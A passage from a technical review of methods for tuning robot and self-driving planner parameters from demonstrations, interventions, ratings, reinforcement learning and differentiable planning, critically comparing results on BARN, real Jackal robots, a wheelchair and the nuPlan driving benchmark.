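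The score penalizes a crash no more than a timeout. Suppose a planner covers this path in 15 seconds in 90 of 100 runs and gets stuck and times out in the other ten, for an average score of 0.30. With more aggressive parameters, it takes 12 seconds in the same 90 runs and crashes in the other ten, yet its average score rises to 0.375.

### Corrections and ratings

In *APPLI*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) let the robot drive with its default DWA settings while one of them followed it. This person intervened four times, twice because the planner could find no way forward and twice because the robot was driving slowly or jerkily. Each time, they took the robot back to where the trouble had begun and steered it through. The researchers then fitted one set of parameters to each of these short drives by matching the person's commands, as in APPLD.

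The robot uses a fitted parameter set only where it recognises the surroundings. Its classifier outputs a confidence along with its choice, and when the confidence is below 0.8, the robot returns to the default parameters, a fallback that APPLD did not have.

On a real course that was new to the robot, APPLI took 59.0 seconds on average, compared with 109.2 seconds with the default settings. A run in which the robot got stuck counted as 200 seconds. The new course had similar kinds of passage in a different order. The parameters also worked in simulation, where APPLI was significantly faster than the default on 44% of BARN's 300 courses and significantly slower on 3%.

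The results got worse when the group also recorded the person driving through places where the default settings already worked well, and fitted parameters to those drives too. The robot then beat the default on only 33% of the simulated courses and did worse on 7%. In some of the added places, the person had driven more cautiously than the planner, and the fitted parameters reproduced that caution. This only made the robot slower, but the method would have reproduced reckless driving in the same way.

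The fallback mattered most when the fitted parameters covered few situations. With parameters fitted to only the two drives that rescued a stuck robot, and no fallback, the robot was significantly slower than the default on half of the courses. Adding the fallback reduced that share to 4%. With all four drives, the fallback made little difference.

These tests measured time but not clearance. One of the fitted parameter sets cut the inflation radius from 0.30 m to 0.02 m, so the soft penalty for closeness starts only within about 2 cm of an obstacle. A very tight gap may require this, and the same set limits the speed to 0.26 m/s. But in an unfamiliar place, only the confidence estimate keeps the robot from using such a small margin where there is more room.

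*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) requires even less skill, because a person only has to rate the robot's driving. A neural network learns to predict the rating for each available set of parameters, and the robot uses the set with the highest predicted rating. In the real-world test, one of the researchers pressed a button whenever the robot drove badly, and the computer recorded every other moment as good. After about 30 minutes of this feedback, the robot crossed an unseen course in 83.9 seconds, against 86.4 for APPLI and 150.5 for the default. The difference from APPLI was not statistically significant.

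When silence counts as approval, a near miss that the person doesn't notice is treated as good driving. The simulated ratings that the group used on BARN don't account for near misses at all. They equal the robot's speed toward the next point on its route, so driving at 1 m/s earns the same rating 2 cm from a wall as 2 m from it. APPLE trained on 250 courses with these ratings and outperformed both the default and APPLI on 50 others, but performance was again measured by time.

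APPLE also depends on demonstrations. The version on the real robot chose among the default parameter set and the sets fitted by APPLI, and Wang and colleagues found that it typically couldn't learn without reasonably good sets to start from.

### Trial and error in simulation

Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) abandoned demonstrations in *APPLR* because parameters fitted to a demonstration usually work only where it was recorded, and because they limit the robot to the level of a demonstrator who may not drive well.

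The second reason is too strong. APPLD's robot finished its maze faster than its driver did, although APPLI's extra drives show that a demonstrator's slowness can carry over to the robot.

APPLR uses reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries out choices and learns which ones bring the most reward. Every two seconds, a neural network receives 720 laser distances, the direction of the next point on the route and the current parameters. It then sets all eight of the DWA parameters that APPLD tuned. The reward is

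R = a × (−1 for each step before the goal) + b × (progress) + c × (−1/d)

where d is the shortest laser distance, and a, b and c are weights that the engineers choose. At 1 m from an obstacle, the last term is −1 × c, and at 10 cm it is −10 × c. Clearance is thus a soft penalty. Training took about six hours on 500 processors.

APPLR was 9.6% faster than the default on its 250 training courses and 6% faster on the 50 courses kept for testing. Xiao and colleagues later repeated the experiment with three training runs and a 70-second penalty for each failure. The gain was 23.2% on the training courses and 14.8% on the test courses, though the test result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). In both experiments, the gain was more than a third smaller on the test courses, even though the same generator produced them.

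APPLR did better on a real course built from cardboard boxes, which it crossed in 34.4 seconds on average. APPLD took 43.2 seconds, even with a demonstration from the same course, and the default took 72.8. Xu and colleagues attributed part of APPLR's lead over APPLD to the demonstrator's conservative driving in places. The course also had more open space than many BARN courses, which favoured a method trained to save time. In tight spots, APPLR drove less smoothly than APPLD.

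Learning without people looks less favourable in a later sequence of four real courses. Xiao and colleagues started with APPLR, then added a demonstration on the second course, an intervention on the third and ratings on the fourth. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Course | Default | APPLR | APPLD | APPLI | APPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 4.4 | | | |
| 2 | 30.2 | 18.6 | 12.5 | | |
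| 3 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 37.0 | |
| 4 | 109.2 | 103.4 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 76.4 |

APPLR was excellent on the open first course but about as slow as the default on the last two. The parameters from the demonstration on course 2 were a third faster than the default on course 3 and 17% faster on course 4, although nobody had given a demonstration on either. So the claim that demonstrations limit a robot to the training environment is also too strong, at least for similar courses. The courses may have been very similar, since Xiao and colleagues describe the third as having an "extra" narrow corridor.

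They then trained APPLR again in simulation, guiding its exploration with the policies that people had taught. Its time on course 4 fell sharply, from 103.4 to 81.6 seconds, but its average across BARN fell only from 24.7 to 24.0 seconds.

### Copying parameter choices

*APPLV* returns to imitation, but its demonstrators choose parameters instead of driving. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the parameters that two existing systems chose in simulation and trained a model to choose the same ones. The two systems were APPLR and a set of rules that an expert roboticist wrote to pick parameters based on factors such as corridor width and obstacle density.

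Recording the parameters themselves avoids the identifiability problem of the obstacle-passing example, because they don't have to be inferred. However, the recorded person or program must already be able to set them well, so being able to drive the robot is no longer enough.

The model starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model already trained on many images and texts. Its input is an overhead picture of the robot's surroundings, with obstacles in red and the planned route in blue, along with earlier pictures and the robot's current speed. A small additional network turns the model's internal activity into planner parameters. Each prediction takes about 0.4 seconds on a separate computer. That would be too slow for a model that controlled the wheels directly, but here the planner keeps driving with the old parameters until the new ones arrive.

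Training minimises the squared difference between the parameters the model predicts and the recorded ones. If the two teachers set the top speed to 0.4 and 1.6 m/s equally often in the same surroundings, the best prediction under this loss is 1.0 m/s, which neither chose. Selecting the data can reduce such conflicts. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts per planner on each of 300 courses, and on the easier courses kept only high-scoring runs. They also discarded about 90% of the moments when the robot made no progress. About 30,000 samples per planner remained.

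Afterwards, they refined the model with reinforcement learning. The reward favours progress and keeping away from obstacles, and penalises time and collisions.

They trained separate models for four planners: DWA, the timed elastic band (TEB), MPPI and DDP. TEB adjusts a chain of robot positions and the times between them. MPPI simulates many random command sequences and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. DDP came second in the 2025 BARN contest. The tests used 300 different courses, with three runs on each. Each cell gives the percentages of successes, collisions and timeouts, in that order.

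| Planner | Expert's rules | APPLR | APPLV, imitation only | APPLV, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 82.5 / 7.5 / 10.0 | 73.2 / 11.9 / 15.0 | 86.1 / 7.5 / 6.4 | 87.2 / 6.5 / 6.3 |
| MPPI | 84.5 / 14.2 / 1.4 | 78.5 / 7.4 / 14.1 | 88.9 / 9.8 / 1.2 | 89.7 / 7.3 / 3.0 |
| TEB | 86.6 / 0.6 / 12.8 | 79.2 / 5.5 / 15.3 | 90.0 / 0.8 / 9.2 | 90.3 / 8.9 / 0.7 |
| DDP | 89.5 / 2.4 / 8.1 | 85.4 / 7.9 / 6.7 | 92.7 / 1.7 / 5.7 | 94.3 / 2.0 / 3.7 |

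APPLV, trained by imitation alone, succeeded more often than either teacher with every planner. The improvement came mostly from fewer timeouts, which were rarer than with either teacher for all four planners. Collisions improved much less. The collision rate was between those of the two teachers with DWA, MPPI and TEB, and lower than both only with DDP. The selection of training data may explain this pattern, since it removed most of the moments when the robot was stuck.

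Lu and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained for this task, to choose the parameters. With DDP, it succeeded in 92.5% of runs, almost the same as APPLV trained by imitation, and collided in only 0.5%, the lowest rate of any method. With DWA, it was five points behind APPLV, so training for the task seems to matter more with DWA, the simpler planner.

More training data didn't steadily improve performance. As Lu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1,500 to 5,500, every planner peaked somewhere in between and then levelled off or got worse. They suggest that the model mainly needs data to learn the relevant features of a scene, and gains little once it has them. The test covers less than a fifth of the full training set, so it can't show what happens near 30,000 samples. All the samples also come from the same 300 courses, so the test doesn't show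 the effect of adding new kinds of place, which might help more.

### Fewer timeouts and more collisions

With TEB, refinement cut timeouts from 9.22% to 0.70% of runs but raised collisions from 0.78% to 8.90%. In 900 runs, that is about 77 fewer timeouts and 73 more collisions. The success rate hardly changed, but the average time fell from 17.6 to 12.5 seconds. The benchmark score improved from 0.429 to 0.441, even though the refined version crashed about eleven times as often.

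The training reward penalised collisions, but apparently not enough to outweigh the time saved. TEB's design may make it easier to trade clearance for speed. *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes TEB's objective as a weighted sum of costs, including closeness to obstacles and travel time, so parameters that favour speed can override clearance.

Refinement reduced collisions with DWA and MPPI and raised them only slightly with DDP, so an engineer who tested it on DWA first would have had no warning of the problem with TEB.

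Lu and colleagues write that predicting parameters preserves "the safety assurances and interpretability of classical systems". Their collision rates don't support the claim about safety, if safety means avoiding collisions. The planners' checks remained in place throughout, but TEB collided in 0.58% to 8.90% of runs, depending only on which method set its parameters. Even for DWA, which has a hard collision check, the rate ranged from 6.5% to 11.9%.

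### From the simulator to the robot

Lu and colleagues then tried the parameters on a real Jackal, with three runs on each of two indoor courses. The table shows how many of the six runs succeeded.

| Planner | Expert's rules | APPLR | APPLV, imitation only | APPLV, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TEB | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MPPI | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| DDP | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

DWA with refined parameters fell from an 87% success rate in simulation to one success in six runs. If its true success rate were still 87% and the runs were independent, a result this bad would occur about once in 5,000 tries. MPPI and DDP each succeeded in all six runs, which is encouraging, but at 95% confidence their true failure rates could still be as high as nearly 40%.

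Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the planners represent obstacles. The standard ROS versions of DWA and TEB depend on a route planned over a costmap, a grid that records where obstacles are. If the robot's position estimate is slightly wrong, obstacles appear in the wrong places on the grid. An inflation radius that normally leaves a gap open can then close it, leaving no valid route. The group's own versions of MPPI and DDP mostly use the laser readings directly and store earlier routes, so a brief error does less harm.

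This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the same DDP software on the same robot, APPLV succeeded in all six runs and APPLR in none, so the choice of parameters also mattered. Earlier robots running ROS's DWA had also crossed unfamiliar real courses using APPLI, APPLE and APPLR. A direct test would be to give DWA an accurate position, or make MPPI use the costmap, and see whether the results changed.

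The times reported for these runs are hard to interpret. A failed run is supposed to count as 120 seconds, so five failures in six runs would give an average of at least 100 seconds, but the reported average for refined DWA is 95 seconds.

The winning team in the 2024 BARN contest, LiCS-KI, trained a network to copy the driving commands of the previous year's winning planner. The team added random disturbances to the demonstrations so that the network would also learn to recover from small errors. The network came first in simulation, scoring 0.476, ahead of the planner it had copied. For the real courses, the team added a separate safety check, because a network that imitates commands has no planner to reject dangerous ones. The robot completed all ten runs on the first two real courses and none of the five on the third, which was much harder.

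The other teams' results make it hard to accept Xiao and colleagues' conclusion, based on the winner's success, that the contest showed no significant gap between simulation and reality. The team that came third in simulation, with a score of 0.380, failed all fifteen of its real runs, while the team that came fourth, with 0.248, succeeded in five and finished second. The real courses had sharper turns and smaller clearances than in previous years, which may explain some of the failures. Every team also had 20 minutes to adjust its system to each course, so even the successes don't show that settings from simulation work unchanged.

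### Learning from people who tune

One way to avoid problems with the simulator is to record expert tuning in the real world. Wang and colleagues did this for LE-Nav, a system for a robotic wheelchair. Experts adjusted the parameters of TEB and DWA while the wheelchair drove through different places, putting the safety of the wheelchair and nearby pedestrians first. The group recorded 53 sequences for TEB and 56 for DWA, each lasting up to a few minutes.

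LE-Nav sends a camera image to a general-purpose vision-language model with five questions. Four are about pedestrians, such as how many there are and which way they are moving, and the fifth is about how difficult the surroundings are. The models were poor at judging how close a person was, so a separate vision system helps estimate distance. A small network trained on the experts' settings then turns the answers into nine planner parameters.

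On validation sequences, the parameters differed from the experts' by less than 10% on average, whichever of three vision-language models answered the questions. Wang and colleagues call this comparable to human tuning, but the average doesn't measure how the wheelchair drives. Nine parameters would also average a 10% difference if eight matched exactly and one was off by 90%, and that error would matter much more in the top speed than in a minor weight.

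Real driving is therefore the better evidence. The group compared LE-Nav with fixed expert settings and with DADWA, a method that tunes DWA by reinforcement learning in simulation. They ran each method three times in each of five scenarios, including a narrow space with unmapped obstacles and a dense crowd. Four of these set-ups did not appear in LE-Nav's training data. They report that LE-Nav completed the tasks in all five scenarios and had the best overall score with both planners. The score combines success, time, comfort and collision risk.

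DADWA often failed at a narrow gate. It had been trained on a virtual copy of the wheelchair, but the real one differed in weight and in its response to speed commands, so DADWA missed the best point to turn. Experts who tune a real wheelchair compensate for such differences without modeling them. The comparison supports learning from real tuning, though DADWA's training had not included a scenario like this one.

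LE-Nav doesn't adjust TEB's obstacle weight, but it can still reduce clearance by raising the weight on travel time. In a weighted sum, doubling the time weight has the same effect on the trade-off between time and clearance as halving the obstacle weight. To protect clearance, engineers would have to limit the ratio of the two weights or impose a hard minimum distance.

The vision-language model's answers also arrive only about once every two seconds. At 1 m/s, the wheelchair travels 2 m between answers, using parameters chosen for an earlier scene. The planner still reacts to obstacles its laser sensor detects, but a delayed answer could leave it with a speed limit meant for an empty corridor.

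Overall, the tuning transferred better to new obstacle courses than from simulator to robot. The gains in speed were smaller on new courses of a similar kind but did not disappear, while on a real Jackal, APPLV worked reliably only with MPPI and DDP. None of these experiments transferred fitted parameters from one planner to another, since both APPLV and LE-Nav trained a separate model for each planner. None tested the tuning on a different model of robot either. An engineer with a new planner or robot could reuse the training method, but would have to collect the data and test for collisions again.

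## Training through the planner, and the nuPlan test of imitation against safe driving

APPLD treats the planner as a black box, so its search must try many sets of parameters to find those that make the robot move more like the driver. That works for eight parameters, but not for the huge number in a neural network that predicts what other cars will do. If the planner minimises a smooth cost, differentiating through the planner avoids this search.

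This makes it much easier to match human paths. But tests on the nuPlan driving simulator suggest that a closer match often doesn't make a car drive better.

### From a path error to a weight

Suppose the planner chooses only a speed u, in metres per second, and its cost is

J = ½(u − 10)² + ½θu²

The first term penalises departures from a reference speed of 10 m/s. The second penalises speed itself, and θ is the weight to be learned. At the minimum, the slope of the cost is zero:

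∂J/∂u = (u − 10) + θu = 0, so u* = 10 / (1 + θ)

With θ = 0.25, the planner drives at 8 m/s.

A real planner chooses a hundred or more numbers at a time and usually has no such formula for u*. But the slope must be zero at the minimum both before and after a small change in θ. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

(∂²J/∂u²) × (du*/dθ) + ∂²J/∂u∂θ = 0

and therefore

du*/dθ = −(∂²J/∂u²)⁻¹ ∂²J/∂u∂θ

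In the example, ∂²J/∂u² is 1 + θ = 1.25 and ∂²J/∂u∂θ is u = 8, so du*/dθ is −6.4. Raising the weight by 0.01 slows the car by about 0.064 m/s.

Suppose the human drove at 7 m/s, and the training loss is ½(u* − 7)². Its gradient is the error times the slope, (8 − 7) × (−6.4) = −6.4, so raising the weight θ reduces the loss. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises θ to 0.314 and lowers the speed to 7.61 m/s. Further steps bring θ to about 0.43, where the planner drives at 7 m/s.

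The planner then uses the fitted weight everywhere. With θ = 0.43, it drives at 70% of any reference speed, so it chooses 21 m/s on a road where the reference is 30 m/s. If the human had slowed down for a cyclist, the planner would drive below the reference speed even where there was no cyclist.

The formula needs only the finished plan, whereas unrolling records every step the solver takes and differentiates through all of them. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, point out that unrolling uses a lot of memory and that its accuracy depends on how many steps the computer records. The formula can also require a lot of computation, because the matrix ∂²J/∂u² grows with the number of time steps. Jin and colleagues derive a version for continuous motion that avoids inverting one large matrix.

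### Where the gradient misleads

Both approaches describe small changes around the current plan, which causes problems when a hard constraint determines the plan. With a speed limit of 7.5 m/s added to the example and θ = 0.25, the planner drives at the limit, because minimising the cost alone would give 8 m/s. A slightly higher θ gives the same speed, so the gradient is zero and training stops, even though the human drove at 7 m/s. The limit stops affecting the plan only when θ passes 1/3, where the slope of speed with respect to θ jumps from zero to about −5.6.

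A soft penalty on speeds above 7.5 m/s would leave a nonzero gradient to train on. Designers who want to train through a planner therefore have a reason to replace hard constraints with penalties, but this weakens the protection that a classical planner is supposed to offer.

The gradient can also mislead when the cost has several local minima. Suppose the human passes an obstacle 1.5 m to its left, while the solver converges to a path 1.5 m to its right. The gradient shows only how the right-hand path would shift as the cost weights change. Moving that path to the left brings it closer to the human's, but also closer to the obstacle. Training may lower the weight on clearance, even though the human and the planner left the same room.

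### Learning the weights and the predictions together

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* presents a system called DIPP, which trains a planner's weights together with a neural network. The network looks at the last two seconds of traffic and predicts how the ten nearest road users will move over the next five. It also proposes an initial plan for the car. A solver then improves this plan by minimising

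½ Σ (ωᵢcᵢ)²

where each cᵢ is a cost and each ωᵢ is its weight. Training compares the finished plan with the human's path and passes the error back to the weights, the initial plan and the predictions. DIPP learns seven of its nine weights:

| Cost | Hand-tuned weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from speed limit | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
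| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Steering rate | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Distance from lane centre | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Heading error | 5 | 3.23 |
| Passing a red light | 10 | 10 (fixed) |
| Coming too close to others | 10 | 10 (fixed) |

The last two weights are fixed so that training can't lower them to imitate a careless driver. But their ratio to the other weights can still change, as with LE-Nav's obstacle weight. Because each weight is squared, lowering the speed weight from 0.1 to 0.055 makes the speed cost 3.3 times smaller relative to the safety cost. This change favours safety, but training on more hurried drivers could have shifted the ratio the other way.

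The two fixed costs are also soft penalties. The DIPP group acknowledges that stopping at red lights should be a hard constraint, but uses a large penalty instead. In the open-loop test, 1.2% of DIPP's plans crossed the stop line at a red light, and 1.8% ran into another road user's recorded path.

Training can also affect safety through the predictions. When a human squeezes past another car, the network can learn to predict that the other car will be farther away than it really will be, which lets the planner reproduce the maneuver without changing its weights. A separate loss discourages this by penalizing wrong predictions. When the group cut that loss to a fifth of its usual weight, the average prediction error rose from 0.74 m to 1.24 m.

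At the usual weight, training the two parts together made the predictions slightly more accurate than training them separately (0.74 m against 0.77 m), so there is no sign that they became unrealistic on average. But in one scene, the network predicted that a cyclist might move in front of the car. The cyclist didn't, but the prediction made the planner slow down, as the human had. This error made the car more cautious, but training rewards any prediction that brings the plan closer to the human's, including one that makes a cyclist seem less of a risk.

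The group trained DIPP on about 8,000 twenty-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded urban traffic. They tested it in closed loop on 100 scenes of up to 15 seconds, with the other road users following their recorded paths.

| Method | Open-loop error at 5 s | Collisions in 100 scenes | Left the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 4.19 m | 40 | 60 |
| Imitation network that also predicts others | 2.90 m | 42 | 58 |
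| Planner with separately trained predictions | 3.47 m | 7 | 0 |
| DIPP | 3.34 m | 5 | 0 |

The network with the smallest open-loop error failed in every scene because its errors compounded. The planners matched the human driver less closely at five seconds, but their penalties for leaving the lane and approaching other cars still applied after a mistake.

This is strong evidence for keeping the planner but much weaker evidence for tuning it this way. DIPP had only two fewer collisions than the planner with separately trained predictions, which could easily be chance. DIPP's failures rose from 5 to 13 with hand-tuned weights instead of learned ones, but that increase may exaggerate the benefit of learning the weights, because the separately trained version also had weights fixed in advance and failed only 7 times.

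The initial plan mattered more than the weights. When the solver started from a plan with no steering or acceleration, failures rose to 17. This is consistent with a good initial plan leading the solver to the right local minimum, but a poor plan may also leave too much to correct.

During training, the solver took only two steps of size 0.4. In the speed example, each step would cover 40% of the remaining distance to the minimum, leaving 36% of the original distance after two. If the network's first guess is 6.5 m/s, a weight of about 0.37 would produce the human's 7 m/s after two steps, but the solver would reach 7.28 m/s if it ran to the minimum. The weight would be slightly wrong because training fitted it to an unfinished plan. The effect seems small in DIPP, because a third step reduced the planning error by only 2%.

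In testing, the solver could take up to 50 steps, and computing a plan took 1.78 seconds on a desktop processor. That is far too slow for a car that needs a new plan every tenth of a second, though the group had not optimised the code.

### Sharing one cost function

In Baidu's EM planner, a coarse search decides whether to yield or overtake, and the later smoothing step can't reverse that decision. Planners with two such stages often use different cost functions for each, so an engineer who changes one stage can disrupt the other. To address this, Sadat, Ren and colleagues at Uber developed a planner that uses the same cost function and learned weights in both stages, described in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019).

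The first stage generates many trajectories for staying in the lane or changing lanes to the left or right, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The second stage adjusts that trajectory with a continuous solver. Comparing alternatives first should also make local minima less of a problem, because the solver no longer has to move the trajectory from one side of an obstacle to the other.

Several of the costs depend on more than distance. The cost for following a car takes into account that the car ahead might brake hard, and the cost for coming too close to an obstacle grows with speed. If a pedestrian is about to cross, the planner sets a stopping point and penalises any trajectory beyond it, even one that steers around the pedestrian.

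Sadat and colleagues report that joint learning improved similarity to human driving and measures of safety. However, the planner rules out only trajectories that the car can't physically follow. A collision just adds a cost to the weighted sum, so protection against collisions depends on the learned weights.

*DTPP* (2023) applies joint training to a branching planner. The planner samples several short trajectories for the car, predicts how others would respond to each, then extends the lower-cost ones in the next stage. According to the survey *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), training passes errors in the cost model back to the prediction model. The planner also uses the learned cost to drop branches, so if that cost is wrongly high for a cautious first move, the planner never evaluates the trajectories that could have followed it.

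Other systems extend the idea beyond prediction and planning. DiffStack (2022) builds a car's control software from separate differentiable modules. *MIND-Stack* (2025) describes a real vehicle on which every step from sensor input to drive output is differentiable, so control errors can train the module that estimates the vehicle's position. Its results are averages per simulation step, which don't establish how often such a vehicle would crash.

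### Rules against imitation on nuPlan

All of these systems learn by matching human paths. nuPlan is well suited to testing whether that leads to good driving, because it scores the same planner in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024, *Towards learning-based planning*) collected its recordings in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The drivers were told to drive naturally and safely, and the dataset excludes automated driving so that planners won't learn an automated system's flaws.

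The closed-loop score gives time to collision and progress a weight of 5 each, keeping to the speed limit 4, and comfort 2. A car that scores zero only for keeping to the speed limit and is otherwise perfect gets 12/16, or 75%. One that scores zero only for time to collision gets 11/16, or 69%. A collision that is the planner's fault multiplies the whole score by 0.5 or 0. Leaving the drivable area or failing to make progress multiplies it by 0.

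The simplest serious competitor is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the desired gap. Engineers set a, v₀, s* and δ by hand. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term alone cancels the acceleration, and at any smaller gap the car brakes.

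Dauner and colleagues had trouble choosing a single target speed, because each value made the car too aggressive or too slow in some scenes. Their improved planner, PDM-Closed, tries five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, each at three positions across the lane. It simulates four seconds of each of the 15 options, assuming that other road users keep their current speed and direction. Then it picks the option that best combines progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. If even that option would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

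PDM-Closed tries several parameter values and checks the consequences of each, instead of learning from a driver which value to use. APPLD tried to solve the same problem with a separate set of parameters for each context. The scores below are out of 100 and come from 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Closed loop, reacting traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
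| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Recorded human path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

IDM beat every purely learned planner in closed loop, and PDM-Closed beat those planners by at least 20 points. PDM-Closed is based on IDM, which also controls the reacting cars in nuPlan. It did just as well when the other cars replayed recorded human driving, which suggests that this overlap didn't give it an unfair advantage. A more serious concern is that its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's, so the planner is partly optimising for the test.

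### Why the closest match drove badly

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of the purely learned planners, but it has no information about other road users. Its only inputs are the centre line of the lane and the car's own motion over the past two seconds. Human drivers mostly follow the lane at a steady speed, so these inputs are enough to predict their path well, but not to avoid hitting a car that stops.

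When the group removed the centre line as an input, adding the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 51 to 38. Past motion predicts a human driver's next move well because people mostly continue what they are doing. In closed loop, though, the past motion comes from the planner's own driving, including its mistakes.

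PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how little the open-loop score reflects driving. It takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to correct only the part more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller doesn't use that part to steer, and a new plan replaces it before the car gets there. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When the network also corrected the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

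Dauner and colleagues describe open-loop and closed-loop scores as negatively correlated, which is too strong as a general rule. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' tests, Urban Driver had the best open-loop score of four planners. Its closed-loop score was lower than IDM's but well above those of another learned planner and a very simple one that drives straight ahead. A better open-loop score can come from better driving, but it can also come from changes that make no difference to driving or make it worse, so engineers can't use it as a substitute for closed-loop tests. APPLD's corridor test supports the same conclusion for small robots.

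This matters for tuning because most of the losses discussed so far are open-loop. DIPP's loss, for example, mainly compares plans with recordings. DIPP still drove far better than the pure imitators, because a planner with explicit costs can't match the human path by ignoring other cars altogether. But tuning can move the planner's parameters in the wrong direction, as it did with IDM's acceleration limit in the first section.

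Karnchanachari and colleagues also tested whether imitation carries over to new cities. They trained Urban Driver only on recordings from Las Vegas.

| City | Open loop | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 91 | 57 |
| Boston | 57 | 50 |
| Pittsburgh | 41 | 32 |
| Singapore | 28 | 18 |

Results were worst in Singapore, probably because traffic there drives on the left. The drop in Boston was small in closed loop but large in open loop, so the open-loop test also misrepresents how well a planner generalises. Some cities may be harder than others, and testing IDM separately in each city would help to distinguish this from a failure to generalise.

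### What replayed traffic leaves out

Replayed traffic can make a planner look worse than it is. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind still moves as recorded and hits the planner's car. nuPlan's scoring is meant to exclude collisions that aren't the planner's fault, but the DIPP tests count every collision. If the planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it, because the recording contains only what the human's car could detect at the time.

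Replaying recorded traffic can also make a planner look better. A car that cuts across a pedestrian's path may avoid a collision because the recorded pedestrian had already stopped for some other reason. The pedestrian can't be startled, hesitate or step back. This applies even to nuPlan's reactive traffic, where only the vehicles react and pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. The reactive vehicles are also unrealistically passive, because they keep strictly to the centre of their lanes.

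These limits also affect what counts as good driving. PDM-Closed never changes lanes, partly because attempts often led to collisions while the car was between lanes. A planner that stays in its lane for 15 seconds can score well, but in real traffic it might get stuck behind a parked truck.

The same recorded human path scored 94 with replayed traffic but 80 with reacting traffic, probably because the reacting cars no longer moved as they did when the human was responding to them. A difference of a few points between two good planners may therefore reflect the simulator as much as the driving.

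### Costs that rank collisions

One response to the gap between imitation and safety is to include collisions in the training loss. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, do this with a ranking method similar to maximum margin planning. Their planner samples 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow, and a neural network gives each a cost between 0 and 100. Training penalises a trajectory i by

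max(0, C(human) − Cᵢ + mᵢ)

so its cost Cᵢ should exceed the human's by at least the margin mᵢ. The margin grows with the distance from the human's path, and increases sharply if the trajectory hits something or leaves the road.

This would help with the pedestrian example from the section on Baidu, where a critic trained on distance alone couldn't distinguish the faster variant from the slower one. Suppose the human's cost is 10, the distance margin is 5 for both variants, and a collision adds 40. The slower variant must then have a cost of at least 15, but the faster one must have a cost of at least 55 if it hits the pedestrian.

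The group tested the margin against two older ranking losses on nuScenes, another collection of recorded city driving. They also tested the planners on 2.58 hours of driving in Germany without retraining them. Distances are averages over the first three seconds.

| Training loss | nuScenes distance | nuScenes collisions | Germany distance | Germany collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMP-style | 0.76 m | 0.33% | 2.29 m | 0.84% |
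| ST-P3-style | 0.61 m | 0.12% | 3.26 m | 0.83% |
| Safety margin | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 2.31 m | 0.68% |

On nuScenes, the planner that stayed closest to the human driver's path had more collisions than the one trained with the safety margin. In Germany, Alpamayo 1.5, a much larger model, also stayed closer to the human's path, at 1.48 m, but collided more often, in 0.87% of cases.

The nuScenes difference is tiny. The nuScenes test set lasts a little under an hour and has two labelled frames per second, so 0.07% and 0.12% correspond to about four and seven frames. The German results rest on more data, but they show that the costs generalise poorly. The group measured how often the network gives an unsafe trajectory a higher cost than a safe one; guessing would score 50%. With the safety margin, it did so 86% of the time on nuScenes but only 63% in Germany, barely more than the 61% with the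 ST-P3-style loss.

Penalising only collisions and leaving the road, with no margin for distance, gave collision rates of 0.11% on nuScenes and 1.48% in Germany. Both rates are higher than with the combined margin, so similarity to human driving seems to help even when the aim is safety. Perhaps human paths avoid dangers that the collision labels don't cover.

The planner can also accept outside warnings, such as a traffic light signal, and raise the cost of any trajectory that would violate them to the maximum of 100. But it then blends the controls of similar sampled trajectories, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and follows the blend without scoring it again. The blend can be unacceptable even when each trajectory in it is acceptable, for instance if two of them pass on opposite sides of a narrow post. Grouping similar trajectories makes this less likely, but a final collision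 check would be safer.

### Checking the plan before driving it

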